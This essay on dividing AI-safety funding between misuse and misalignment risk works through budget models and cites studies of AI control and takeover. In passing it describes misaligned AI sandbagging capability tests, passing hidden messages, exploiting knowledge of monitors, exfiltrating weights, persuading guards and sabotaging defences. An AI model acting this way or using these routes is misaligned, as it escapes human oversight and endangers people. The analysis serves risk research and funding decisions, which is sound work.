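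A misuse catastrophe could affect existential risk more by changing the chance of AI takeover than by being existential itself. Suppose such a catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening and a 1% chance of proving existential if it does, which gives 0.05 percentage points of existential risk. If it would also raise or lower the chance of takeover by three percentage points, the indirect effect is 5% of three points, or 0.15 points. That is three times as large, but nobody knows whether it would increase or reduce the total risk. Neglecting misuse in the hope that a disaster would make people more careful about AI would be reckless.

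A funder can still make a good response more likely by preparing one in advance. When the next alarm comes, politicians will probably use proposals that already exist. Congress already has a bill that would extend DNA screening to every supplier. An equivalent bill for advanced AI would specify which test results should stop a model's release, who would check them, and what a company would have to show before the release could resume. Drafting it would cost a small part of $10 million and would need to be finished before the next alarm.

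## Work that serves both goals and work that sets them against each other

A law that stopped companies from releasing models with dangerous abilities would reduce both risks, because those abilities are dangerous whether a person or the model itself directs them. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) proposes that people stop separating misuse from misalignment. He expects that once AI systems work as agents, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to do something harmful by itself. An agent that arrived at the same goal on its own would take much the same steps, since it would also need money and computers and have to avoid notice.

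### What survives of the distinction

Ngo thinks that people who try hard to prevent misuse will end up doing much of the technical work that prevents misalignment. The table lists three of the parallels. A backdoor is a hidden trigger planted in a model during training, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards.

| Work against misalignment | Work against misuse | Common problem |
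|---|---|---|
| Monitoring what an AI does | Monitoring what users ask for | Searching huge records for signs of harm |
| Finding a model that behaves well until it sees its chance | Finding a backdoor | Some inputs make behaviour change abruptly |
| Stopping AIs from passing each other hidden messages | Stopping jailbreaks | An input can make an AI do something harmful |

Ngo thinks the organisation involved matters more for governments than whether a human or an AI is in charge of it. Someone who fears terrorists with bioweapons may want powerful models to stay closed, while someone who fears a state's weapons programme may want them open, because the state will have such models anyway and open ones help everybody else prepare. Similarly, a misaligned system on one server in the Bahamas is a very different problem from the same system running throughout a major army. Ngo would sort threats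 into "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately, and ask how large each one is.

An older post, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argues that hardly anybody wants to destroy the world, but many people would accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. If a company knowingly releases a poorly tested system, any resulting disaster would be neither intended nor unforeseeable.

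These are good reasons not to build two sets of monitoring software. But Ngo's definition leaves out the attackers who worry biosecurity funders most, since a cult that wants to kill everyone isn't seeking power. The distinction still affects how a funder should spend money.

Preventing misalignment means persuading a fairly small number of AI developers, and the governments that oversee them, to change how they train and release models. Preventing misuse also requires cooperation from DNA suppliers, water utilities and hospitals. The threat of prison or retaliation may deter a human attacker, but nobody knows what would deter an AI.

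Misuse and misalignment also produce different evidence of danger. A malicious customer has to ask for something, and may have a criminal record or a suspicious order history. Checking customers' identities does not reveal a misaligned system's goals, which may show only in its reasoning and behaviour. The system may also have information about what its monitors are looking for.

Human skill limits a person using a chatbot to plan an attack much more than it limits an escaped AI agent. The person has to know what to ask, notice wrong answers and do whatever the model can't. An escaped agent could do the planning itself. Over six months, it might earn money, recruit and train followers, and work through tens of thousands of questions with no company watching. Arresting the leader often ends a human plot, but an AI could have copies elsewhere. The poor results of Active Site's novices are therefore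 reassuring about amateurs using narrow AI, but much less so about amateurs directed by an AI.

### Measures that help with both

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) points out that anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it has learned, is effectively in the developer's position and can retrain the model to serve new goals. A misaligned system trying to escape would have to get the same files out of the same data centre. Limiting how much data can leave and who can approve a transfer therefore obstructs both. The two threats overlap only partly, because a model that writes its developer's code may already have access that an outside thief would need months to gain. Good security is also hard to achieve, and the paper notes that the NSA, the CIA, Google and Microsoft have all had severe breaches.

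Capability tests serve both goals because an ability to break into networks is dangerous whether a criminal or the model itself decides to use it. Testing a model with its refusals in place measures what an ordinary user could do with it, while testing it without them comes closer to measuring what someone who stole it could do, or what the model could do in pursuit of its own goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want routine evaluations to cover misuse by the developer and by thieves as well as by users. A misaligned model might also do badly on the tests on purpose, a problem that doesn't arise when the only concern is human misuse.

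Incident reports are useful partly because victims often can't tell who attacked them. The intruder may be a criminal or, as at Hugging Face, an AI agent taking a test. A report on how the intruder got in lets other companies fix the same weakness, which protects them against both. Reports of failed attempts would also help, since failed attempts are far more common than disasters. Companies have a reason to keep embarrassing incidents quiet, so a reporting scheme probably needs either legal force or protection for those who report.

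Rules that make cloud companies check who is renting their computers also serve both goals. They make it harder for a criminal to run a stolen model, and they would force an escaped AI to find a person to rent computers for it.

The two goals may overlap most in physical and digital defences. An AI that planned to kill people with a pathogen would have to obtain DNA and get the disease past the same detectors, respirators and air filters as a terrorist would. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* emphasises an advantage of this approach over alignment. If people could stop an AI when it tried to do harm, it would not matter who had built it, who was giving it orders or whether somebody had removed its safeguards.

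### Routes the defences don't cover

The same essay doubts that present defences could stop a superintelligence. A RAND paper suggests that several existing kinds of safeguard might, including cryptography and "air gaps", which keep a computer off every network. The essay replies that human attackers have already beaten some of these. For example, Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, crossed an air gap.

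The essay finds RAND's ideas about resisting persuasion more promising. Suppose a superintelligence has a 20% chance of talking any one guard into opening a door. If five guards must all agree, its chance falls to 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. But this assumes that an argument that works on one guard is no more likely than any other argument to work on the rest.

A superintelligence might also discover a weapon that nobody has thought of. An engineer in 1900 who designed a city to withstand fire, flood and artillery would have had no reason to prepare for an atomic bomb. Similarly, defences against known pathogens and software flaws can't fully protect against an opponent that does new science. They may still force it to use slower or more conspicuous methods, which could give people time to respond.

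Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more hopeful about defence. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) considers one ending of the AI 2027 scenario, in which misaligned AI systems kill nearly everyone with bioweapons. Buterin argues that if the best AI can cover forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, as in the scenario, the second-best AI should be able to fit buildings with sensors, germ-killing lamps and filters.

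Kokotajlo (2025), the scenario's lead author, agrees in the online discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that an aligned rival could build such defences in time, but doubts that one would exist. He expects a few companies to have gained too much power by then, and fears that aligned systems six months behind the leader would lose. Another commenter, Abram Demski, adds that the defensive technology would come from AI, so misaligned systems working together could fail to produce it or produce bad versions.

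Tom Davidson suggests that a company's staff could check its AI by asking human experts for the 50 most promising defensive projects and comparing them with the AI's own list. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubts that enough employees would agree on what the omission meant. Davidson also thinks a six-month lead may matter little if new physical infrastructure takes years to build.

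Defences that people install before a superintelligence exists are much less vulnerable to sabotage by AI. A respirator made in 2027 will still work even if the AI systems of 2030 are misaligned. Early funding for biosecurity therefore protects against AI takeover more than later funding does, though only for the routes that those defences cover.

### Obedient machines

Alignment can also make misuse worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a dilemma about AI systems that are better than humans at virtually every kind of thinking. Such a system may take over if it is misaligned, but if it does whatever its operators want, it may give them enough power to subjugate everyone else. A would-be dictator couldn't carry out a long plan with a system that ignored orders, so this kind of misuse depends on alignment having largely worked.

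The conflict between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse doesn't seem to follow from the meaning of "alignment". A system that served the goals of every being whose interests count morally would leave nobody outside that group to harm. But existing methods can serve almost any goal. The best known, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model towards the kinds of answer that people have rated highly, so whoever chooses the raters or writes their instructions can choose what the model learns. Another method changes a model's internal activity to make it more honest, but can also be used to make it less honest.

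Training models to refuse harmful requests only partly prevents misuse, because jailbreaks and retraining can defeat it. Features meant for safety can also enable misuse. A system that lets people correct its goals, for example, also lets whoever controls it replace good goals with bad ones.

This has already happened on a smaller scale. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, cite a report that China's internet regulator makes developers prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse. About half concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Developers elsewhere use the same technique to stop models from explaining how to build a bomb. This kind of censorship could help a tyranny last, which is one of the main ways a recoverable disaster might become permanent. Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, but they ask researchers to consider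 who else will use it.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also think alignment may be worth its side effects, and they look for work with fewer of them. Robustness research tries to keep a model behaving well when it gets unfamiliar or hostile prompts, without making it follow orders more closely. AI control limits and monitors what a system can do in case its goals are bad, which doesn't depend on making the system obedient either. A third possibility is to build systems whose goals are limited in time and scope, so that they have less to gain from power.

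They also discuss a system that is itself determined to resist misuse. A very capable system might succeed, but customers may not want an assistant that overrules them. If its goals turned out to be wrong, the same determination would make those goals harder to correct.

Rules and institutions seldom involve this trade-off. Independent risk assessments, legal liability and less competition between developers should all reduce one risk without raising the other, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung would give such measures more weight than narrowly technical ones. They see open weights as an exception, because releasing them helps independent safety researchers and spreads power more widely but also helps attackers.

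The trade-off gives funders a reason to prefer some alignment projects over others. If a new method lowers the chance of takeover by two percentage points but raises the chance of a permanent dictatorship by half a point, it still removes 1.5 points of existential risk, three-quarters of what it first appeared to. The trade-off is also little reason to favour DNA screening, which would do little to hinder a dictator with a superintelligence. The effect is probably milder for narrow AI, but a model that follows instructions better will also be more useful to an attacker.

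### The incentive to race

A developer who mainly fears misalignment has good reason to go slowly and to want everyone else to do the same. One who mainly fears what a rival would do with an obedient superintelligence may decide to hurry. If that developer also considers itself more responsible than the rival, every month it spends on safety seems to bring the rival closer to winning.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how strong the incentive to race can be. Suppose two developers are competing, and only the first superintelligence matters. It has a 10% chance of taking over if its developer is careful and a 20% chance if its developer races. A developer who races against a careful rival finishes first 80% of the time. If both race or both are careful, each has an even chance of finishing first. One developer thinks there is a 5% chance that it would misuse an obedient superintelligence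 catastrophically, and a 40% chance that its rival would. The table gives that developer's estimate of the chance of avoiding both a takeover and catastrophic misuse.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 70% | 56% |
| Developer races | 72% | 62% |

Racing looks better whatever the rival does. If the rival thinks the same way about the developer, it will race too, and both will end up with 62% instead of the 70% they could have had. The incentive to race in this example comes entirely from distrust. If the developer thought its rival equally trustworthy, being careful would be better in both columns.

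A campaign that stresses what a hostile government or a reckless company might do with AI could therefore increase the risk of misalignment, even if it is accurate. Rivals have more of a common interest in preventing misalignment, because both lose if either one's system takes over. An agreement that each could verify would move them from the bottom right of the table to the top left. Most other precautions, such as audits, licences and protection against jailbreaks, appeal both to people who fear misuse and to people who fear misalignment.

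### Whether aligned superintelligence would end misuse

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence for a deadly virus. An aligned system refuses, but Nielsen thinks this solves very little, because other organisations will build systems that don't refuse. Armed forces will want no limits on what their systems can find out, and many open-source developers object to such limits on principle. Nielsen cites a group including the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain an open model to be far more helpful about pandemic pathogens. Active Site's trial suggests that more helpful answers don't necessarily lead to success in a laboratory, but Nielsen is considering systems that could also do much of the physical work.

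His underlying claim is that a deep understanding of nature is useful for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics contributed to semiconductors and modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons. There may be a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill nearly everyone. Nobody knows of one, but if it exists, superintelligence might find it in years instead of centuries. It would then matter little whether humans controlled the system that found it.

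Nielsen also thinks alignment research brings that moment closer. RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough to be a popular product, and its success drew enormous sums into building more powerful systems. Companies will keep paying for this kind of safety because it helps sell their products. Nielsen therefore advises people to work on what the market won't pay for, such as better governance and defences across society.

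Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, compares making an aligned AI to making a safe match. Societies control fire mainly through building materials, alarms and inspections rather than through safer matches. The United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fires. That spending was roughly 150 times what the main donors expect to give to AI safety in 2026. Comparable protection against new technologies might require a lot of surveillance, and Nielsen worries that whoever runs it will gain power over everyone else. One partial remedy is encryption that lets a supplier screen a DNA order without reading it.

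The opposing view is that superintelligence would supply the defences. *Alignment is not all you need* describes a version in which existing measures can handle most misuse, with AI helping to improve them, while misalignment is the problem nobody knows how to solve. Others argue that human institutions can only buy time, and that an aligned superintelligence could watch for threats far more reliably. It might also decline to develop technologies faster than people could learn to manage them. Scientists have already shown some of this foresight by warning about mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise, before anyone had made one.

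Whether aligning superintelligence would also protect against misuse depends largely on how many superintelligences there are. If one aligned system were far ahead and its owners used it for defence, it might suppress every later plague. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a similar argument to Nielsen, who agreed that alignment would matter in such a world but expected companies to do that work. The system's owners would also hold the power that worries Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung. If many organisations had superintelligences, somebody would probably run one without safeguards, and the defences would have to work everywhere.

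Nielsen argues persuasively that alignment alone wouldn't guarantee safety, which weakens the hope that solving it would bring the long, secure future that makes permanent loss so serious. His advice about funding is less convincing. Companies pay for good behaviour that customers can see, and a system that behaved well only until it could take over would sell just as well as an aligned one. The market may therefore produce far too little research on telling the two apart.

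### Whether warnings compete for attention

Critics say that existential-risk campaigns distract people from harms AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a well-known example, a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI poses risks today.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group saw five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group saw five about immediate harms, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome,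 how likely the outcome was within ten years, or how large its impact would be.

The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The last column gives the result after correcting for the many hypotheses tested, which reduces the risk of mistaking chance findings for real effects.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
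| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |

Only the fall of 0.42 points suggests distraction, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment. In that experiment, every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites their result to support the broader claim that concern about one AI danger rarely crowds out concern about another.

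That may be true of public concern, but a funder can learn less about misuse from the experiments. The immediate harms they covered were things like bias, misinformation and job losses, not engineered plagues or attacks on power grids. Participants could also worry more about everything at once, whereas a legislator with one free hour can't give all of it to each of two bills. None of the 19 outcomes that Hoes and Gilardi measured involved dividing a budget.

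Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. Campaigners may therefore win more support for regulating AI by talking about jobs, but voters who want their jobs protected won't necessarily want to pay for alignment research or DNA screening.

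## Rules for dividing a limited budget

A funder who wants to prevent as much expected harm as possible should divide the money so that the last dollar prevents as much harm in one field as in the other. Suppose the last $1 million for alignment research prevents 3 units of expected harm and the last $1 million for DNA screening prevents 2. Moving $1 million from screening to alignment would then prevent about one more unit. Each further move would help less, because the best remaining alignment projects would already have money and some good screening projects would have lost it, until the last $1 million prevented equal harm in both fields and moving more would no longer help.

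Sometimes even the first dollar spent in a field prevents less harm than the last dollar spent elsewhere. That field should get nothing, even though the returns on an extra dollar stay unequal.

### A worked example

Suppose a funder has 10 units of money. A misuse catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and a permanence probability *q* of 1%. A takeover has a 5% chance of happening and a *q* of 1. A recoverable catastrophe costs 1 and a permanent one costs *K*. If nobody spends anything, the expected losses, or stakes, are:

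misuse: *S*ₘ = 0.10 × (0.99 + 0.01*K*)

takeover: *S*ₜ = 0.05*K*

Spending *x* on either risk multiplies its probability by e^(−0.3*x*). The first unit removes about 26% of the risk, the next removes 26% of what is left, and so on. The marginal return is therefore 0.3 × *S* × e^(−0.3*x*). Setting the two marginal returns equal, with total spending of 10, gives:

spending on misuse = 5 + ln(*S*ₘ/*S*ₜ)/0.6

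When the two risks have equal stakes, the budget is split evenly. Each doubling of one risk's stakes relative to the other's shifts about 1.2 units of the budget to it, until the other receives nothing.

| *K* | Takeover stakes ÷ misuse stakes | Misuse gets | Takeover gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 25 | 0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 0 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 0 | 10 |

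The split is even when *K* is about 2, and misuse gets nothing once *K* passes about 66. Moral views therefore matter a great deal at the low end of the scale, where a funder who counts only deaths would be. At the high end they stop mattering. When *K* is very large, nearly all of the stakes in misuse come from its 1% chance of being permanent, so *K* multiplies both sides and cancels out:

0.05*K* / (0.10 × 0.01*K*) = 50

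Raising *K* from a thousand to a million is no reason to change the budget. The budget can still change with *q*, or the amount of risk that money removes. When *K* is very large, misuse gets 0.8 units if its *q* is 4% and 2.3 units if its *q* is 10%.

Uncertainty about *q* also tends to increase the share of the budget that goes to misuse. Suppose a funder thinks *q* is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. Expected loss depends on the average, which is about 5%, and at that value misuse gets 1.2 units. If the funder used the geometric mean of 1% instead, misuse would get nothing.

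Misuse gets nothing in the lower rows partly because the budget is small. When *K* is very large, a funder should spend the first 13 units on takeover, which lowers takeover's remaining stakes to the level of misuse's, and then split the rest equally between the two. A funder with 20 units would therefore spend about 3.5 on misuse.

The funder doesn't have to get the split exactly right, because a moderate error adds little to the expected loss compared with ignoring the larger risk. With *K* = 10, the expected loss is 0.61 before any spending and 0.10 after the best split. An even split leaves 0.14, and spending everything on reducing takeover risk leaves very nearly the same. Spending everything on reducing misuse leaves 0.51.

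### When one risk is easier to reduce

The first example assumed that money was equally effective against both risks. Now let *K* be very large, give misuse a *q* of 10%, and suppose spending reduces the chance of misuse ten times as fast, at a rate of 0.9 per unit against 0.09 for takeover. The first sliver of money then prevents:

misuse: 0.9 × 0.10 × 0.10*K* = 0.009*K* per unit

takeover: 0.09 × 0.05*K* = 0.0045*K* per unit

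At first, a unit spent on preventing misuse does twice as much good as one spent on preventing takeover, although takeover has five times the stakes. Once misuse has received about 0.8 units, the chance of a misuse catastrophe has halved, and further spending does equal good in either area. From then on, takeover should get ten of every eleven units, so misuse ends with about 1.6 of the budget's 10 units and takeover with 8.4.

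The same spending lowers the probability of misuse from 10% to about 2.3% and the probability of takeover from 5% to about 2.3%. Misuse gets the first money because it is easy to reduce, and it gets little afterwards because that early spending has already removed much of the risk. People who argue that misuse deserves priority and people who argue that alignment deserves most of the budget could therefore both be right.

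### Where the rule fails

Both examples add the two expected losses, which is accurate only if the risks are small. For instance, a funder who thinks takeover is 60% likely should count only 40% of the long-term benefit of preventing a plague.

Adding the losses also assumes that one disaster doesn't change the chance of the other. Suppose a misuse catastrophe with a *q* of 1% would raise the chance of takeover by three percentage points. Its *q* for budgeting is then about 4%, and in the first example misuse gets 0.8 units instead of nothing. If it would lower the chance of takeover by three points, the catastrophe would count as good for the long-term future under the formula. A funder with a very large *K* therefore relies heavily on guesses about indirect effects.

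Comparing only the next dollar also requires returns to fall smoothly. Suppose *K* is 10 and alignment research achieves nothing until it receives 8 units, which cut the chance of takeover from 5% to 1%. A funder who compares only the next dollar will see no return from alignment and put all 10 units into misuse, leaving an expected loss of 0.51. Spending 8 on alignment and 2 on misuse leaves 0.16. With thresholds like this, the funder has to compare whole plans.

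The best split also depends on which smooth curve describes the returns. If benefits rise with the logarithm of spending and the two fields are equally tractable, each should get money in proportion to its stakes. If the stakes are 50 times higher for misaligned superintelligence, misuse would get about 0.2 of the 10 units instead of nothing. The logarithmic rule can't be right for very small sums, since it implies that the first dollar has an unlimited return. But it is a reason to distrust any formula that leaves a field with no money.

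Some projects reduce both risks, and their value should include both reductions. At the best split for *K* = 10, one more unit spent on specialised work against either risk prevents 0.016 of expected loss. A computer-security project that reduced each risk at a rate of 0.2 per unit, a third slower than the specialised work, would prevent 0.021, so it would be the best use of the next unit.

### Why several catastrophes need one decision

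*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) explains why a government can go wrong if it evaluates large projects to prevent catastrophes separately, asking only whether each is worth the cost.

In the simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen in the future unless somebody prevents them, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, now and later. Welfare at each date is −1 divided by consumption, so losing a given amount reduces welfare more when people are poorer.

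| Policy | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

The best policy is to prevent only one of the two catastrophes, even though preventing either would be worthwhile on its own. Society would give up as much as 40% of consumption to prevent either one, and doing so costs 35%. But once society has paid to prevent one, people are poorer today and the future they are protecting is already better off. Preventing the other is then worth only 33% of their remaining consumption and still costs 35%.

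Choosing the best project first and then considering the next can fail too. Martin and Pindyck convert each project's benefit and cost into changes in welfare, and show that the benefits add up while the costs multiply. The best set of projects has the highest value of:

(1 + sum of benefits) / product of (1 + each cost)

Suppose one large project has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, and two small projects each have a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25. The large project is the best single choice, scoring 1.33 against 1.28 for each small one. Adding one small project raises the score to 1.39, and adding the second lowers it to 1.37. Someone choosing one project at a time would therefore stop at the large project and one small one, even though the two small projects alone score 1.41.

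Martin and Pindyck also applied the method to seven real dangers, using numbers they call speculative. They assumed that bioterrorism strikes often and does modest damage, while a climate catastrophe is rare and severe. With a moderate aversion to large losses, the best policy was to prevent bioterrorism and accept the climate risk. With a stronger aversion, it was the reverse. Mega-viruses were worth preventing in both cases. The list did not include AI takeover, which would not suit the model well because the model assumes that growth continues after a catastrophe shrinks the economy.

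That assumption also explains an apparent conflict with Thorstad's argument that a second extinction threat makes preventing the first less valuable. In Martin and Pindyck's main model, a second catastrophe makes preventing the first more valuable, because a further loss hurts people more if they expect to be poorer. A funder working on misuse has to allow for both effects, because a likely recession or war raises the value of stopping a plague for the people who live through the recession or war. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, estimated that preventing major pandemics was worth more than 10% of annual consumption, and that a good part of that value came from the background risk of economic disasters.

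A foundation with $10 million can ignore this interdependence, which arises when one large project, or many small ones together, would make a whole society noticeably poorer. The $1.8 billion that AI safety donors expect to give in 2026 is less than 0.002% of world output. The interdependence would matter to a government considering spending several per cent of national income on each of several dangers.

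### When the funder is unsure about *K*

Now suppose the funder doesn't know *K* but thinks it is equally likely to be 1, in which case misuse would get 6.2 of the 10 units, or 1,000, in which case misuse would get nothing.

One approach is to maximise expected value across the moral views, weighting each by its probability. The average *K* is about 500, so the whole budget goes to reducing takeover risk. The usual objection is that the view with the highest stakes determines the allocation almost regardless of how plausible it is. The view that *K* = 1,000 would determine the whole budget even if the funder gave it only a 7% probability.

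A deeper problem is that the answer depends on the unit. That average set the harm of a recoverable catastrophe at 1 on both views. The funder could just as well set the harm of a permanent catastrophe at 1,000 on both. The harm of a recoverable catastrophe is then 1,000 on one view and 1 on the other, for an average of about 500, which makes a permanent one only twice as bad. With this unit the budget splits evenly, whereas with the first one misuse gets nothing, and neither unit is obviously right.

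Another approach is to give each view a share of the money. Coefficient Giving does this with its largest decisions, dividing money among four worldviews, which are sets of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it. The four concentrate on global health, catastrophic risk, scientific progress and animals. In *Worldview Diversification*, Coefficient Giving argues that there may be no common scale for comparing such views, so it sets the shares largely by how credible it finds each view overall.

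There is also a practical reason to split the budget. Giving ten times as much to one cause might do only twice as much good, according to *Worldview Diversification*, from Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient's money. If so, the last nine-tenths of the money does only as much good as the first tenth, and some of it would probably do more elsewhere. Splitting the budget also keeps staff ready to expand whichever field later evidence favours.

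The main objection is that dividing the money this way doesn't do the most good by anybody's standard, which Coefficient Giving accepts as a consequence of its uncertainty. The shares also depend on how the funder draws the boundaries between views. Both AI risks fit Coefficient's catastrophic-risk worldview, so its method helps determine how much goes to catastrophes rather than to chickens or malaria, but not how much goes to alignment rather than biosecurity.

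A funder could still apply the idea to *K*. Suppose one manager believes *K* = 1 and controls half the budget, and another believes *K* = 1,000 and controls the other half. The second manager spends all 5 of their units on takeover. The first manager wants misuse to receive 6.2 units in total, so after seeing this they spend all 5 of theirs on misuse.

Dividing a budget into separate shares can waste chances to cooperate. Suppose two managers control 5 units of money each. Each thinks a dollar spent on computer security does 70% as much good as a dollar spent on their own favourite project, and that the other's favourite does no good. If each funds their own favourite, each gets 5 units of what they value. If they pool the money and spend all 10 units on security, each gets 7.

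A funder can bargain between moral views by imagining a delegate for each one, with influence in proportion to the view's probability, and asking what deal the delegates would reach. One standard rule, from the mathematician John Nash, picks the deal with the largest product of the two delegates' gains, measured from what each would have without a deal. Multiplying all of one delegate's numbers by a thousand doesn't change which deal the rule picks, so the funder doesn't need a common unit for the two views.

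Bargaining has the weakness that its result depends on what happens if the delegates disagree. In the worked example, if no deal means that nobody spends anything, Nash's rule gives misuse 4.1 units. If no deal means that each delegate spends half the budget, misuse gets 5, because no other split would please both. Moral philosophy doesn't establish which no-deal outcome is fair. The delegates are also imaginary, so the funder has to decide what they would accept, and can easily make them agree to what the funder already wanted.

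### How large the budget should be

All these rules divide a fixed sum. The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how large the sum should be. In his model, one person represents society and chooses between consuming now and spending to reduce a single, one-time risk of extinction. The best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies:

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of remaining life

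Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in spending. Cautious values are 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 years of consumption for the value of a life. Their product is 1.8%, which implies that society should spend a little under 2% of its income on reducing the risk.

The full model uses the same kind of exponential curve as the worked examples, but adds a part of the risk that no amount of money can remove. In the main case, extinction has a 1% chance of happening after ten years. Money can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. That is roughly $4.6 trillion a year for the United States, based on his figure for income per person.

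This result gives no weight to future generations. Including one future generation as large as the present one raises it to 29.5%. The size of these figures comes mainly from the value of about $10 million that American agencies put on preventing a death.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other uncertain quantities. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, mostly when the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

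The model is good evidence that a selfish society could have reason to spend far more than anyone does now, provided that spending reduces the risk. Jones assumes the effectiveness figures, so the model is not evidence that it does. The field also has too few grantmakers and researchers to use trillions of dollars next year, even if a formula produced that figure. And because the model combines malicious use and rogue superintelligence into one risk, it can't be used to decide how to divide money between them.

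### Where a laboratory should find computing power

An AI company has to take resources for safety from its other work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power among research to make models more capable (initially 50%), research to make them safer (5%) and serving customers (45%). In the model, humans could permanently lose control during the 18 months between fully automated coding and AI that beats top experts. A regulator wants to reduce this risk while limiting how much service customers lose and how long any new capability is delayed.

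The best plan follows the equal-returns rule, under which one more unit of computing power should be worth the same in safety research, capability research and serving customers, counting its effects on later safety and service. It is difficult to decide whether the computing power for extra safety research should come from customers or from capability research.

If the company takes computing power from customer service, customers get less service during the 18 months, but every new capability arrives on time. If it takes computing power from capability research, better models arrive later, and the company must wait longer before it no longer needs computers for that research and can use them to serve customers. In Gan's main case, the company should take the computing power from customer service if customers could use more than 63.5% of its total computing power after that research ends,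 because a delay would then deprive them of a lot of service. If they could use less than that, the company should take it from both.

The main limit on lost service allows a constant 14.8% of computing power to go to safety research, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Doing more of the research early cuts the chance to 51% for the same loss of service. The best plan starts with more than a third of all computing power in safety research and returns to 5% halfway through capabilities development. Early findings reduce all the risk that follows, and customers lose less at the start because the company has fewer computers and weaker models to serve them with. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%, the same approach cuts it to 14%.

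The advice on whether to take computing power from customers or from capability research reverses if capability research uses more than about 64% of the company's computing power, because slowing it then causes less delay. Gan notes that at least 73% of Anthropic's computing expenses in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and concludes that such a company should slow capability research. But the 73% includes free users and internal work, so capability research's share could be below the threshold. A regulator willing to accept a much larger loss of service should also take more from capability research, because each further cut in service hurts customers more than the last.

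The risk figures depend on untested assumptions. Gan takes the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project. To set the productivity of safety research, he assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would lower that figure to 40%. The large benefit of extra safety research therefore follows from a judgement that such research works well. The model also includes only one company, which obeys the regulator, and leaves out any response from rivals. In the main case, the danger ends when the 18 months are over.

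Gan's model treats the danger as misalignment, so it doesn't divide computing power between misalignment and misuse. It does show that a funder has to know what each kind of safety work displaces, because a million dollars' worth of computing may also slow the arrival of the danger if it is taken from capability research, but doesn't if it is taken from customers.

### Small donors and governments

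A small donor should usually give everything to one field. In the example where misuse was easier to reduce, the first money spent on misuse did twice as much good as the first money spent on takeover. A gift of 0.01 units changes those returns by less than 1%, so money spent on misuse still does almost twice as much good after the whole gift. Splitting the gift evenly would lose about a quarter of the good it could do.

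That advice depends on what other people have already given. If others have spent 3 units on each risk, the easy gains against misuse have already been made, and another dollar does nearly six times as much good against takeover as against misuse. The small donor should then give everything to alignment. The donor needs to know how actual spending differs from the best overall split, but doesn't need to divide their own gift the same way.

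Coefficient Giving points out that philanthropy has no equivalent of bankruptcy, so donors can take larger risks than investors, who diversify to avoid ruin. It thinks that smaller donors, or those who are confident in one worldview, may reasonably focus on one area. Overall funding is still diversified, because other people fund other areas. A donor who specialises can also learn enough about one field to tell good projects from bad ones.

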